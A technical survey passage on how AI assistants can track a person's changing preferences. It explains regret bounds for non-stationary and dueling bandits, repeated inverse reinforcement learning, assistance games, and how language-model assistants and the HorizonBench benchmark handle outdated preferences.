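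Assos and colleagues show that this saving is much harder to get when preferences are continuous, such as weights on d features. For losses such as squared error, an efficient algorithm that learns afresh after each of S switches has a regret of order dS. An algorithm that remembers the m distinct preferences could achieve md + S, but the number of candidate preferences the known method must consider grows exponentially with d. With 128 features and 100 switches between two preferences, these regrets are 12,800 and 356, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under a conjecture about how hard it is to find hidden structure in random networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much less than S√d, which is about 1,130 in this example. An assistant that stores a short list of the person's past styles avoids this problem, as long as the person returns to one of them.

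### What the theorems assume

The bounds so far assume that the assistant learns after each task how well every option would have done. This is roughly true when the person edits a draft into the message she wants, since the assistant can count the edits that each alternative would have needed. This count makes long drafts look better than they are if she leaves in sentences she would never have asked for. If she only rates the draft she received, the assistant learns the loss of that option alone, which is called bandit feedback. If she only compares drafts, the assistant doesn't observe any losses.

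Daniely and colleagues use a simple argument to prove that guarantees for short stretches don't hold under bandit feedback. Suppose full drafts have been worse than short ones for a long time. To do well on every stretch of 30 tasks, the assistant has to try at least one full draft in each, in case the person's preference has changed. Over 1,000 tasks, that means about 33 drafts she probably won't like. If it tries them less often, it can miss an entire stretch in which she wanted them. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) adds that less noisy feedback makes it easier to estimate how good each option is, but doesn't remove the need to check options that may have improved.

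Tracking the person over the whole record remains possible. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose regret is of order √((S + 1)NT) for every S, without knowing S. In the example with ten options and five switches, this is about 245. But the bound also has a factor of log⁴ T, which exceeds 2,000 at T = 1,000, so for now the result is only of theoretical interest. The bound also requires the losses to be fixed in advance. If they can depend on the learner's earlier choices, no single algorithm can achieve the optimal rate for every S.

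The recorded losses also have to reflect what the person wants, and they don't if her careless answers favor one kind of draft. Independent noise affects tracking regret less, because it also raises the competitor's recorded loss. If she picks the better of two drafts 88% of the time, choosing the wrong kind adds 0.76 to the recorded loss on average, so a regret of 76 corresponds to about 100 wrong drafts. Noise weakens bounds based on V_T more. Even if her preference never changed, losses computed from her choices would reverse on 21% of tasks, giving a V_T of about 210 and a bound of about 600.

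Fixed-Share's bound still holds when the assistant's earlier choices affect later losses, but low regret then means less. Regret is calculated by scoring the competitor on the preferences the person actually had, although she might have developed different ones if she had received the competitor's drafts. Suppose an assistant always writes full drafts, and a person who wanted short ones gets used to full ones and comes to prefer them. Once she has preferred full drafts for longer than she preferred short ones, no fixed choice would have done better by this measure, and the assistant's static regret is zero.

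## Following preferences from comparisons alone

Fixed-Share needs losses, which an assistant doesn't observe when it offers two drafts and sees only which one the person picks. Theorists call this the dueling bandit problem. At each task, the learner shows two of K options and observes which one the person prefers. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives the usual reason for studying it: people find comparisons more natural than ratings and make them more reliably.

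### What the assistant can't see

A preference matrix lists the chance that each option beats each other option. Suppose there are three kinds of draft, with values of 2, 1 and 0 in the Bradley–Terry model:

| Chance that the row beats the column | Short | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Medium | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Full | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option more than half the time. In this example, it is the short draft. Its gap over another option is its probability of winning minus 0.5, which is 0.23 against medium drafts and 0.38 against full ones. The regret on each task is the winner's average gap over the two drafts shown. Showing a short and a full draft gives a regret of (0 + 0.38)/2 = 0.19, and the regret is zero only if both drafts are short. Since no gap exceeds 0.5, total regret over 1,000 tasks can't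 exceed 500.

Now suppose the assistant has stopped offering full drafts, and their value to the person rises from 0 to 4. She would pick a full draft over a short one 88% of the time, but she still picks a short draft over a medium one 73% of the time. Nothing the assistant observes has changed, so neither CUSUM nor Bayesian change-point detection would detect the shift, however long it ran.

### Bounds for a known amount of change

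In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) proved the first dynamic regret bounds for this problem. If the preference matrix changes S times, their algorithm's regret is of order √(S·K·T). For gradual drift it is of order (V_T·K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V_T is the sum of the largest changes in any matrix entry from each task to the next. With K = 10 styles and T = 1,000 tasks, the bounds are about 224 for five changes and 215 for V_T = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can improve on either bound by more than a logarithmic factor. The rate for S changes is the same as when the person scores each draft, so comparisons are about as good as scores in this respect.

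The algorithm, DEX3.S, makes two copies of a learner compete.

1. Each copy keeps a weight for every style and picks one at random. It usually picks in proportion to the weights, but with probability γ it gives every style the same chance.
2. The person compares the two drafts. The copy that picked the better one gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.
3. Each copy divides its reward by the probability with which it picked that style, so a rarely picked style gains more from a win. It then raises the style's weight accordingly.
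4. Each copy returns a small share of the total weight to all styles, as in Fixed-Share.

Each copy does best by picking whatever beats the other's choice, so they settle only when both favour the Condorcet winner.

The random picks in the first step ensure that the assistant keeps testing styles it has given up on, but they are frequent. The theorem sets γ to 2√(SK/T), which is 0.45 in the example with five changes, so at least 64% of the pairs would include something other than the current favourite. These settings also depend on S. If S is unknown, the bound rises to S√(KT), or 500, which is too large to guarantee anything.

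Even when S is known, the bound includes a factor of at least ln(KT), or 9.2 here. With a constant of 1, the bound would drop below the largest possible regret only after more than 30,000 tasks. In simulations with up to a million rounds, DEX3.S did only slightly better than a version without the sharing step. The simulated changes were small, so the best style may often have stayed the same.

### Detecting an unknown number of changes

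*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed the need to know S. Its bound also depends only on how many times the Condorcet winner changes. In one of the paper's examples, the same option beats each of two others 55% of the time throughout, while the preference between those two reverses completely at every task. The preference matrix therefore changes at every task, but the bound counts zero changes because the winner stays the same.

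It detects changes by occasionally bringing back styles it has dropped.

1. Begin with a "good" set that contains every style. At each task, show two styles picked at random from those still in use.
2. Drop a style if another has beaten it over some past stretch of tasks by more than chance would explain.
3. At random times, start a replay, which brings back all styles for 2, 4, 8 or more tasks. A style that does badly in a replay also leaves the good set.
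4. When the good set is empty, start again from the beginning.

The algorithm almost never drops the winner while it remains the winner, so an empty set means that the winner has changed. Suppose only short drafts are left in the set when the person comes to prefer full ones. The next replay long enough to reveal the change removes short drafts, which empties the set, and the assistant starts again.

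The probability that a replay of m tasks begins s tasks after the last restart is 1/√(ms). Over 1,000 tasks without a restart, this schedules about 44 replays of two tasks, 11 of 32 tasks and 4 of 256 tasks.

The regret is of order K√(S·T), with an extra factor of log³ T, which is about 330 at T = 1,000. With ten styles, 1,000 tasks and a constant of 1, a style would have to fall behind by about 2,200 before the assistant dropped it. A style that loses every comparison falls behind by only 500 on average, so the assistant would hardly ever drop one.

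Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found a similar problem in MASTER, a related method that learns from scores and also schedules its learners at random. They proved that its tests for change can't trigger in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. In their simulations, MASTER consistently did worse than methods that restart when a quickest-change-detection test, the family that includes CUSUM, detects a change.

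### Significant shifts

Even a change of winner may hardly matter if it is brief or the old favourite remains almost as good. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) therefore counts only significant shifts. With K styles, a style has significant regret over a stretch of n tasks if the current winner's gaps over that style add up to at least √(Kn). With ten styles, that takes an average gap of 0.32 over 100 tasks, or 0.1 over 1,000. A significant shift occurs once every style has had significant regret over some stretch since the previous shift, so none occurs while at least one style remains safe to use. With ten styles, a new favourite that lasts fewer than 40 tasks can't cause a significant shift by itself, because no gap exceeds 0.5.

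Suk and Agarwal asked whether an algorithm can achieve regret of order √(K·L·T), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. The answer depends on two properties of the preference matrix.

- Strong stochastic transitivity requires the gap between a and c to be at least as large as each of the other two gaps.
- The stochastic triangle inequality requires the gap between a and c to be no larger than the other two gaps combined.

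The matrix for short, medium and full drafts satisfies both transitivity and the triangle inequality, since 38 is more than 23 and less than 23 + 23 = 46. If the person picked short over full only 60% of the time, transitivity would fail, because 10 is less than 23. If she always picked short over full, the triangle inequality would fail, because 50 is more than 46. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both.

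If either transitivity or the triangle inequality can fail, no algorithm achieves the rate. In Suk and Agarwal's proof, a coin flip before each task decides between two preference matrices. In one, the person very slightly prefers short drafts to medium and medium to full, but always picks short over full. The other reverses all of these preferences. Medium drafts are safe throughout because they only lose narrowly, so there are no significant shifts. But every comparison comes out 50–50 on average, so the assistant can't tell which style is safe. Every algorithm has regret of at least T/8 on some version of this problem. This example violates the triangle inequality, and a similar one violates transitivity.

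A preference that reverses at random from task to task looks more like a hidden change of context than like drift, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary drift. But the triangle inequality could easily fail for real drafts. Someone might not notice one extra sentence, or a second one after that, but still clearly object to ten extra sentences.

When both properties hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, achieves the rate up to a factor of log³ T. It always shows its current favourite beside another style picked at random, and it also uses replays. The two properties let the assistant judge a style by its results against the favourite alone, so it doesn't have to test every pair. This reduces the factor K in ANACONDA's bound to √K.

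*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) relaxes the conditions. It requires only that the winner beats each rival by at least as wide a margin as any other option does, and the rivals may beat one another in a cycle. A change doesn't count if one option stays close to the winner in all its comparisons. But the regret is of order S^(1/3)·K^(2/3)·T^(2/3), where S is now the number of periods between changes that count. With ten styles and 1,000 tasks, that is 464 even with a single period.

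If all the options beat one another in a circle, there is no Condorcet winner. The same paper then compares the assistant with the Borda winner, the option most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent. The best possible rate is of order (S·K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

### Comparing nearby options

These methods treat each style as a separate option. When options lie on a scale, such as message length, the assistant can compare two neighbouring points to learn which way to move. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, August 2026) uses this idea to convert comparisons into the slopes that standard algorithms for convex losses need. For length, each task has four steps.

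1. Take the current best guess w, and show one draft of length w − δ and one of length w + δ.
2. Observe which one the person prefers.
3. Treat the choice as an estimate of the loss's slope, with the loss falling towards the draft she chose. Every estimate has the same size, in proportion to 1/δ, but the average is close to the true slope.
4. Pass the estimate to a standard algorithm, which moves w.

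With several features, the assistant changes them all at once in a random direction.

Each comparison is very noisy. For T = 1,000, the method sets δ to at most 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the loss changes by 1 per unit of length, the two drafts differ in loss by 0.18, so under the Bradley–Terry model the person picks the better one only 54% of the time.

For a moving target, the regret is of order T^(3/4)·√(1 + P_T/D), where D is the width of the scale, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the path length P_T. If the preferred length moves by a total of ten times the width of the scale over 1,000 tasks, this is about 590, compared with 105 for an assistant that sees the loss of every length. Average regret per task shrinks over time only if P_T grows more slowly than √T, which excludes steady drift. Adaptive regret is of order T^(3/4), or about 178, so it is uninformative for stretches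 much shorter than 178 tasks.

Because the loss is convex, moving towards the best length never makes a draft worse, so the assistant can look for improvements by making small changes in length. This fails if the person likes both three lines and a full page but dislikes everything in between. Every small step away from three lines would then look like a mistake, and the assistant might never discover that she had come to prefer the full page. The proof also assumes that earlier drafts don't affect later losses, which rules out induced drift.

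### How often to show a worse draft

When the styles are unrelated, the assistant has to keep showing some that it thinks are worse. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves this for learners that receive scores. If a learner's regret grows only logarithmically when preferences are fixed, its regret must be at least of order T/log T when they can change. Such a learner tries inferior options only about log T times in T tasks, so it can miss a change for about T/log T tasks.

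A rough calculation shows how often an assistant should check. Suppose the person picks the better of two drafts 88% of the time. The CUSUM test with a threshold of ln 1000 then needs about five comparisons to detect that an alternative has overtaken the favourite. The assistant shows the alternative beside the favourite once every n tasks, and otherwise shows only the favourite. Each check costs half the gap, and each change costs the full gap for about 5n tasks. With S changes, the total is

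gap × (T/(2n) + 5nS)

which is lowest at n = √(T/(10S)). With nine alternatives to check in turn, the first term is nine times as large. The best number of checks over 1,000 tasks is then:

| Changes in 1,000 tasks | One alternative | Nine alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 5 | 224 | 671 |

So even if the person changes her mind only once in 1,000 tasks, the assistant should use about one task in ten to show her a draft it thinks is worse. With ten styles and five changes, this rises to two tasks in three. An assistant that can rule out most styles in advance needs to show far fewer of these drafts.

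Whether checking pays off depends on how likely a change is. Suk and Agarwal simulated 50,000 comparisons among ten options, either with a fixed preference or with four changes that each shuffled the whole ranking. The total regret was:

| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filtering, designed for fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
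| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

If these were the only two possibilities, METASWIFT would be the better choice whenever the chance of four changes was above about 21%. But a person would have to make 27 comparisons a day for five years to reach 50,000, and few people's tastes change so completely.

Regret is also an imperfect measure of the burden exploration puts on the person. It counts half the gap even if she ignores the worse draft and sends the better one, but it leaves out the time she spends reading both. In *Recycling History*, Sankagiri, Etesami and colleagues (2025) propose showing one item and asking the user to compare it with one from their past. In their simulations, this could lead to much lower regret than comparing only items recommended together. An assistant could check on an abandoned style the same way, by asking whether today's short message was better than a full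 one from last spring. It wouldn't have to write another full draft, though the person would have to remember the old one or reread it.

Corrections reduce the need for exploration much further, because they can reveal that the person wants something the assistant didn't show. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if each correction identifies the right action, an assistant that updates after its first error makes a number of mistakes proportional to the number of times the person's preferences change. Five changes would then lead to about five wrong drafts. Real edits are less informative, but an assistant that sees how the person edits its drafts should need far fewer deliberate checks than one that sees only which draft the person picked.

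## Assistance over a sequence of tasks

Most of the methods so far choose among the same few styles at every task. But an assistant may help a person decline an invitation in one message and explain a budget in the next, and it has to infer what she would want in the second from her corrections to the first.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from what they do. Behaviour in a single task can't identify those values, because infinitely many sets of values would lead to the same behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore considers an assistant that serves the same person across many tasks. It splits the reward into a task reward R_t, which the assistant knows and which changes from task to task, and a personal reward θ, which is hidden from the assistant and never changes.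 In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the task reward is for parking successfully, and the personal reward includes courtesy towards other drivers.

Each option has d features, listed in a vector x, and its value is (θ + R_t)·x. The assistant picks the option it considers best. If this option is worse than the person's own choice by at most a tolerance ε, she is satisfied and the assistant learns nothing. Otherwise she is surprised and shows the assistant what she would have chosen.

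To limit the number of surprises, the assistant keeps an ellipsoid that contains every value of θ it still considers possible, and acts as if the centre c were the true one. A surprise means that her option x* beats the assistant's option x by more than ε under θ, although x looked at least as good under c:

(θ + R_t)·(x* − x) > ε

(c + R_t)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

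(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The task reward cancels, so the surprise carries over to every other task. It tells the assistant on which side of the centre θ lies. The assistant discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest, which shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove values within ε/2 of θ, so the shrinking has to stop, and the total number of surprises is at most

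2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε)

If each component of θ lies between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 48 surprises for two features and 680 for eight, however many tasks there are. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε) surprises when someone else chooses the tasks.

The argument fails if θ changes, because the assistant never restores values it has ruled out. Suppose the only feature is length, and θ runs from −1 (short) to 1 (full). The person's θ is −0.6, and three surprises have narrowed the possible range to between −0.75 and −0.5. Then θ changes to 0.6. Each further surprise makes the assistant discard the lower half of the remaining range, so the range shrinks towards −0.5 and never reaches 0.6. If the task rewards don't favour either length, every later draft will surprise the person.

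The same proof suggests a repair. While θ is fixed, the range can't become shorter than ε/2, or 0.05. After the change, three surprises would shrink it from 0.25 to 0.03, which can happen only if θ has moved or she has made a mistake in a demonstration. If her demonstrations contained no mistakes, an assistant that started again whenever the range fell below 0.05 would surprise her at most 35 times over five changes. With eight features, it could take hundreds of surprises to reach a contradiction.

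### Why tolerance for noise doesn't cover drift

In a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimization, the person shows her choice at every task, and regret is the total value lost through the assistant's choices. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a method with regret of at most order d ln T, where d is the number of features and T the number of tasks. Ignoring constants, this is about 55 for eight features and 1,000 tasks. The computation needed per task does not increase as the record grows. If the person's choices are imperfect, the bound increases by a term of order √(Δ·d·ln T), where Δ is the total value she loses through her own choices.

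This regret measures both her choices and the assistant's against a single fixed objective, so it has the same weakness as static regret if she changes her mind. Treating drift as one more imperfection does not remove that weakness.

Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, count corrupted choices instead. For some kinds of problem, such as picking a fixed number of items from a list, they prove a regret bound of order d log d, which doesn't grow with T. If C of the choices are corrupted, the bound is C + 1 times as large. Someone who changes her mind after 500 of 1,000 tasks may make 500 choices that don't fit her earlier preference, which would multiply the bound by 501, so the guarantee covers occasional slips but not a lasting change.

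Newer work, including *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026), still assumes a fixed objective. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) allows the objective to change and gives a dynamic regret of order √T·(1 + V), where V is the total distance the preference moves. For T = 1,000 and V = 10, √T·(1 + V) is about 350. The experiments cover only two stylised resource-allocation problems.

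### When the person is still learning what she wants

All of these methods assume that the person knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to find out by trying options. At each task, she requests an option based on her experience so far, and the assistant supplies either that option or another. She then finds out how much she likes it, but the assistant sees only her requests.

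If she already knew what she wanted and only made random mistakes, the assistant could supply whatever she had requested most often, and its total regret would stay finite even over an endless sequence of tasks. If she is still learning what she wants, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose she tries one full draft, the recipient happens to react badly, and she goes back to short ones. An assistant that always supplies her most common request will never give her another full draft, so she won't discover that full drafts usually work better. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when a person always requests what has worked best so far.

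The assistant can fix this by supplying every option now and then, but less and less often. The person then keeps learning about all of them, and if she most often requests the option that has given the best results so far, her most common request eventually becomes the one that is best for her.

A person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Someone who requests the same option again after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on an option, because even the best option sometimes gives a bad result. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last result was good, and use this to run the best known learning strategy itself.

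Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, in which each result was simply good or bad. They trained one assistant for each way of learning, and another that assumed the person already knew the best option and made occasional mistakes. The table gives the change in the number of good results compared with no assistance:

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained for this person | Assistant that assumes she already knows |
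|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has worked best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what she wanted was worse than no assistant in every case but one. The loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since an assistant that simply followed her requests would have lost nothing. An assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner could also do harm, but the one trained for the learner in the first row helped all four imperfect learners. Across many variants, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the person's first five requests revealed more about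 the best option (correlation −0.82).

The study models a person whose requests drift as she learns, even though the options' true value never changes. An assistant that mistook her early requests for settled preferences would stop her from learning. No real people took part in the study.

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, find that catering to what people already know has a similar drawback. In their main example, an algorithm chooses which of three medical tests a doctor sees before predicting a patient's risk. The tests' true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Each test the doctor doesn't see adds the square of its true weight to the expected error, and each test the doctor sees adds the square of the difference between its believed and true weights.

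For a single patient, hiding the first test is best, with an error of 0.0925 compared with 0.2525 for showing all three. But if the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, showing all three reduces the error to zero from the second patient on, while continuing to hide the first leaves it at 0.09. By the third patient, showing all three has the lower total error, 0.2525 against 0.2725. Noti and colleagues prove that showing more informative tests becomes worthwhile when the algorithm gives more weight to future decisions or the person learns faster.

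When someone comes to like full drafts after seeing more of them, there may be no fact for them to learn, unlike when a doctor learns how much weight to give a test. The assistant may have created the preference it seems to have revealed.

### The online assistance game

In an assistance game, the person can adapt to the assistant as well. The two share one reward, but only the person knows the preference state it depends on. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for one such game, helping someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. With its help, a simulated player completed more of the house (80% against 71%) with fewer actions (158 against 200). However, the plan stays the same throughout each game, so the assistant never has to deal with drift.

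*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets the preference state change at every task. Each task has three steps.

1. The human observes her current preference θ_t and takes an action h_t, such as writing a brief or a detailed request.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with an action a_t of its own, such as a draft.
3. Both receive the reward r(h_t, a_t; θ_t), which lies between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this number but doesn't learn what another draft would have earned.

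The human's action can affect the reward directly, since a detailed request takes time to write, but it also acts as a signal. A human policy π_H gives a signal for every preference, and an assistant policy π_A gives a response to every signal. Together they work like a code. Assistance regret compares the reward earned with that of the best fixed code in hindsight, multiplied by a factor α:

Assistance regret = α × max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ r(π_H(θ_t), π_A(π_H(θ_t)); θ_t) − Σ r(h_t, a_t; θ_t)

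Suppose the person wants a short draft on 500 tasks, a full one on 400 and a medium one on 100, and a draft scores 1 if it is the right kind and 0 otherwise. If she has only two signals, the best code uses a brief request for short drafts and a detailed request for full ones. It scores 900, regardless of the order in which her preferences come. If she moves from wanting mostly short drafts to wanting mostly full ones, the code stays the same and she sends detailed requests more often.

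A fixed code can therefore cope with drift, but only if the human signals her current preference at every task. If she writes the same request regardless of what she wants, there is only one signal, and the best fixed code produces the same kind of draft for every task. Assistance regret with α = 1 then equals static regret, so this guarantee does little for the woman who never tells her assistant that she now wants full drafts.

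### Why the guarantee is for 63% of the best reward

With 10 possible preferences, 5 signals and 10 kinds of draft, there are 5^10 × 10^5 codes, or nearly a trillion, which is far too many to compare one by one. The first simplification is to choose only the assistant's policy, meaning one response for each signal, because once that policy is fixed, the human can always pick the signal that gets the best result.

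The value of these responses also has diminishing returns, since adding one helps less when the others already serve most preferences. For problems with this structure, efficient algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and the paper proves low regret for α = 1 − 1/e.

The paper also shows that no efficient algorithm can do better in general. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which asks which k sets from a larger collection together contain the most elements. If each kind of draft satisfies some set of preferences and the human has k signals, finding the best code means finding the k drafts that together satisfy the most preferences. Guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, so an efficient learner with a higher α would imply RP = NP. This would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem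 in NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

In the example above, 63% of the best reward is 569, so a pair with zero regret by this measure could still get 431 of 1,000 drafts wrong. The hardness result concerns large problems, though. With two signals and ten kinds of draft, the assistant has only 100 possible policies. An algorithm could check them all, so the limit needn't apply.

### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

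Even if an efficient algorithm can find a good code, the human and the assistant have to choose it separately. The paper's solution gives them different roles.

1. The human plans for both of them. After each task, she works out a good code from her preferences so far, with an algorithm that rarely changes its answer.
2. At the next task, she sends the signal that her half of the code prescribes for her current preference.
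3. The assistant runs a separate copy of Fixed-Share for each signal, in a version that needs only the reward of the chosen draft. The copy for the signal it received picks the draft.
4. The assistant updates that copy with the reward and leaves the others unchanged.

The assistance regret is then at most the regret of the human's plan plus the assistant's tracking regret, where the number of switches is the number of times the plan changes code. The bound also includes a small term for the chance that the plan changes code unusually often. The human should therefore change code rarely, and the assistant should adapt when the code changes.

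The assistant tracks the human's way of signalling, not the preference state. At first, a brief request might mean that she wants a short draft. Later she might use brief requests for routine reports that she wants in full. The copy of Fixed-Share for brief requests then has to learn the new meaning, while the copy for detailed requests keeps what it has learned. If she instead comes to want full drafts more often but signals them as before, the assistant has nothing to relearn.

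With M_H signals and M_A possible responses, the regret is of order

M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(M_A·T) + M_A · M_H · √T

Any assistant with the best possible rate of tracking regret achieves this, so the assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives. The average regret per task shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With two signals, ten kinds of draft and a constant of 1, the bound on total regret for 1,000 tasks is over 20,000, although the total reward can't exceed 1,000. The bound drops below the number of tasks only after more than ten billion tasks.

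A second version reduces the rate to √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. It requires the human and assistant to agree, before the first task, on a random string of signals and a way to spell out any assistant policy in signals. Whenever the human's plan changes, she sends the string and then spells out the new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. With two signals and 1,000 tasks, the string is 20 signals long, and the chance of it ever appearing by accident is at most 1 in 1,000. Spelling out the policy takes about seven more signals.

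A real person who was going to signal differently would tell her assistant in a sentence, rather than through 27 requests that ignore what she currently wants. The √T result is therefore better read as evidence that explaining a change saves a lot of relearning. It is still not known whether two players can reach the same rate without an agreed code.

### When preferences respond to past play

Both upper bounds assume that the sequence of preferences is independent of what the human and the assistant do. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing all earlier tasks, then in some games no pair of learning algorithms can keep its regret per task below

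(M_H − 1)/(2M_H + 2)

With two signals, this is 1/6, or about 167 drafts in 1,000.

The proof for two signals uses three preferences (short, medium and full) and a reward of 1 for the right draft. A preference leads to the right draft more than half the time only if the assistant responds to some signal with that draft more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one kind of draft, so two signals serve at most two of the three preferences. At every task, the adversary chooses a preference that leads to the right draft at most half the time, so the pair earns at most 1/2 per task on average. In hindsight, the rarest of the three preferences came up at most a third of the time, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned at least 2/3 per task, which is at least 1/6 more than the pair earned.

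The proof also assumes that the human and the assistant make their random choices independently. If they could secretly agree before each task on a randomly chosen preference to leave out, every preference would be communicated two-thirds of the time.

The lower bound is for exact regret (α = 1), while the upper bounds are for α = 1 − 1/e, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder assistance becomes when preferences respond to past play. In the example with two signals, 63% of 2/3 is 0.42, which is less than the 1/2 that the pair might earn, so the construction gives no useful lower bound on regret against the weaker benchmark. With four signals, 63% of 4/5 is 0.506, which leaves a regret of about 0.006 per task. With nine signals, the regret is about 0.07 per task.

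It is also a worst case, and people are unlikely to behave like the adversary, who always moves to a preference that the pair communicates badly. For example, if someone gets used to the full drafts her assistant keeps sending, her preferences shift towards what it already does well. The upper bounds don't apply to her either, because her preferences depend on the assistant's actions.

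## How language-model assistants handle changed preferences

The learners in the last three sections store preferences as numbers that they can raise or lower. An assistant built on a language model mostly stores text, and a sentence such as "she likes short drafts" doesn't automatically count for less as it gets older. How well the assistant handles a change depends on where it stores the old preference and what prompts it to revise the entry.

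### Where an outdated preference survives

The simplest design gives the model the whole conversation history at every task. The person's old request for short drafts is still there, and the model has to work out from later messages that it no longer applies. Long histories are expensive to process, so many assistants search them and pass on only the passages that resemble the current request. This can make the change harder to detect, because a search prompted by a new request for a draft can return the old remark about short drafts and miss the message in which she mentioned her promotion.

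Other assistants write notes about the person. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* describes one such system, PAHF. When PAHF learns something new, it looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, a language model merges them. Otherwise, PAHF saves the new information as a separate note. An outdated preference can therefore remain in its own note, contradicting the new one. It can also remain in a merged note, because PAHF prompts the model to combine both pieces of information.

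A learned user vector, a list of numbers that summarises the person, has no single entry to correct when a preference changes, so the old preference loses influence only as new feedback outweighs it. *LATTE* (2026) tries to forecast how a person's vector will change. On Amazon reviews, its error in matching the person's wordiness was 0.219, compared with 0.266 for a vector that discounts old reviews and 0.284 for one that doesn't.

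An assistant that never updated its view of a user's preferences would do fine most of the time. In the online records of *PersonaMem-v3*, 77% of 1,554 sustained interests were reinforced over time, 13% faded and 8% grew into a new focus. An assistant can therefore have a good average score over all tasks even if it never updates, so a useful test has to measure performance on changed preferences separately.

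### HorizonBench

*HorizonBench*, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests how assistants handle changed preferences, using 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user's history covers six months and averages about 4,300 conversation turns. The program that writes the histories keeps a hidden record of every preference. When a life event changes some of these preferences, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preferences, though some show up in later conversations.

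One simulated user runs a restaurant. After a breakup in September, she asks for stories and imagery when she needs support. In November she announces she is running for city council, and the hidden record of her preferences changes from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model must choose between a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, quick tips and a sympathetic reply. All five would suit the request, so the model needs her history to tell that she would prefer the plan.

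Li and colleagues tested 25 models on the full histories. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and the average was 26.3%. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average. All 25 models chose it more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

This excess is small, and nearly all of it comes from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models used to write them. On the o3 questions, just under a quarter of the total, the outdated answer accounted for 38.2% of errors. On the other two sets it accounted for 25.7% and 24.6%, about what we would expect if errors were spread evenly. The tested models also did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed (27.9% correct, against 25.1% for changed ones). The main result is therefore stronger evidence that models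 struggle to work out what a user wants from a long history than that they struggle with changes in particular.

### Why some models score below chance

Ten of the 25 models, including GPT-5 at 13.5%, scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. They kept 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates, compared with the roughly 33% they would have kept if the five models had guessed at random.

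If the best-sounding of the five replies is also the right answer, at least one of the five models will probably pick it, and the question is dropped. In the questions that remain, the best-sounding reply is therefore usually wrong, and a model that ignored the history and picked it would score close to 0%. GPT-5's below-chance score of 13.5% shows only that the replies themselves often misled it, not that it had less information about the user than a random guesser.

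The filter also affects Claude Opus 4.5's score, so 52.8% isn't an estimate of how often it would serve a real user well. It scored 73.7% with a looser filter, which kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, and 53.2% on comparable questions under the strict filter.

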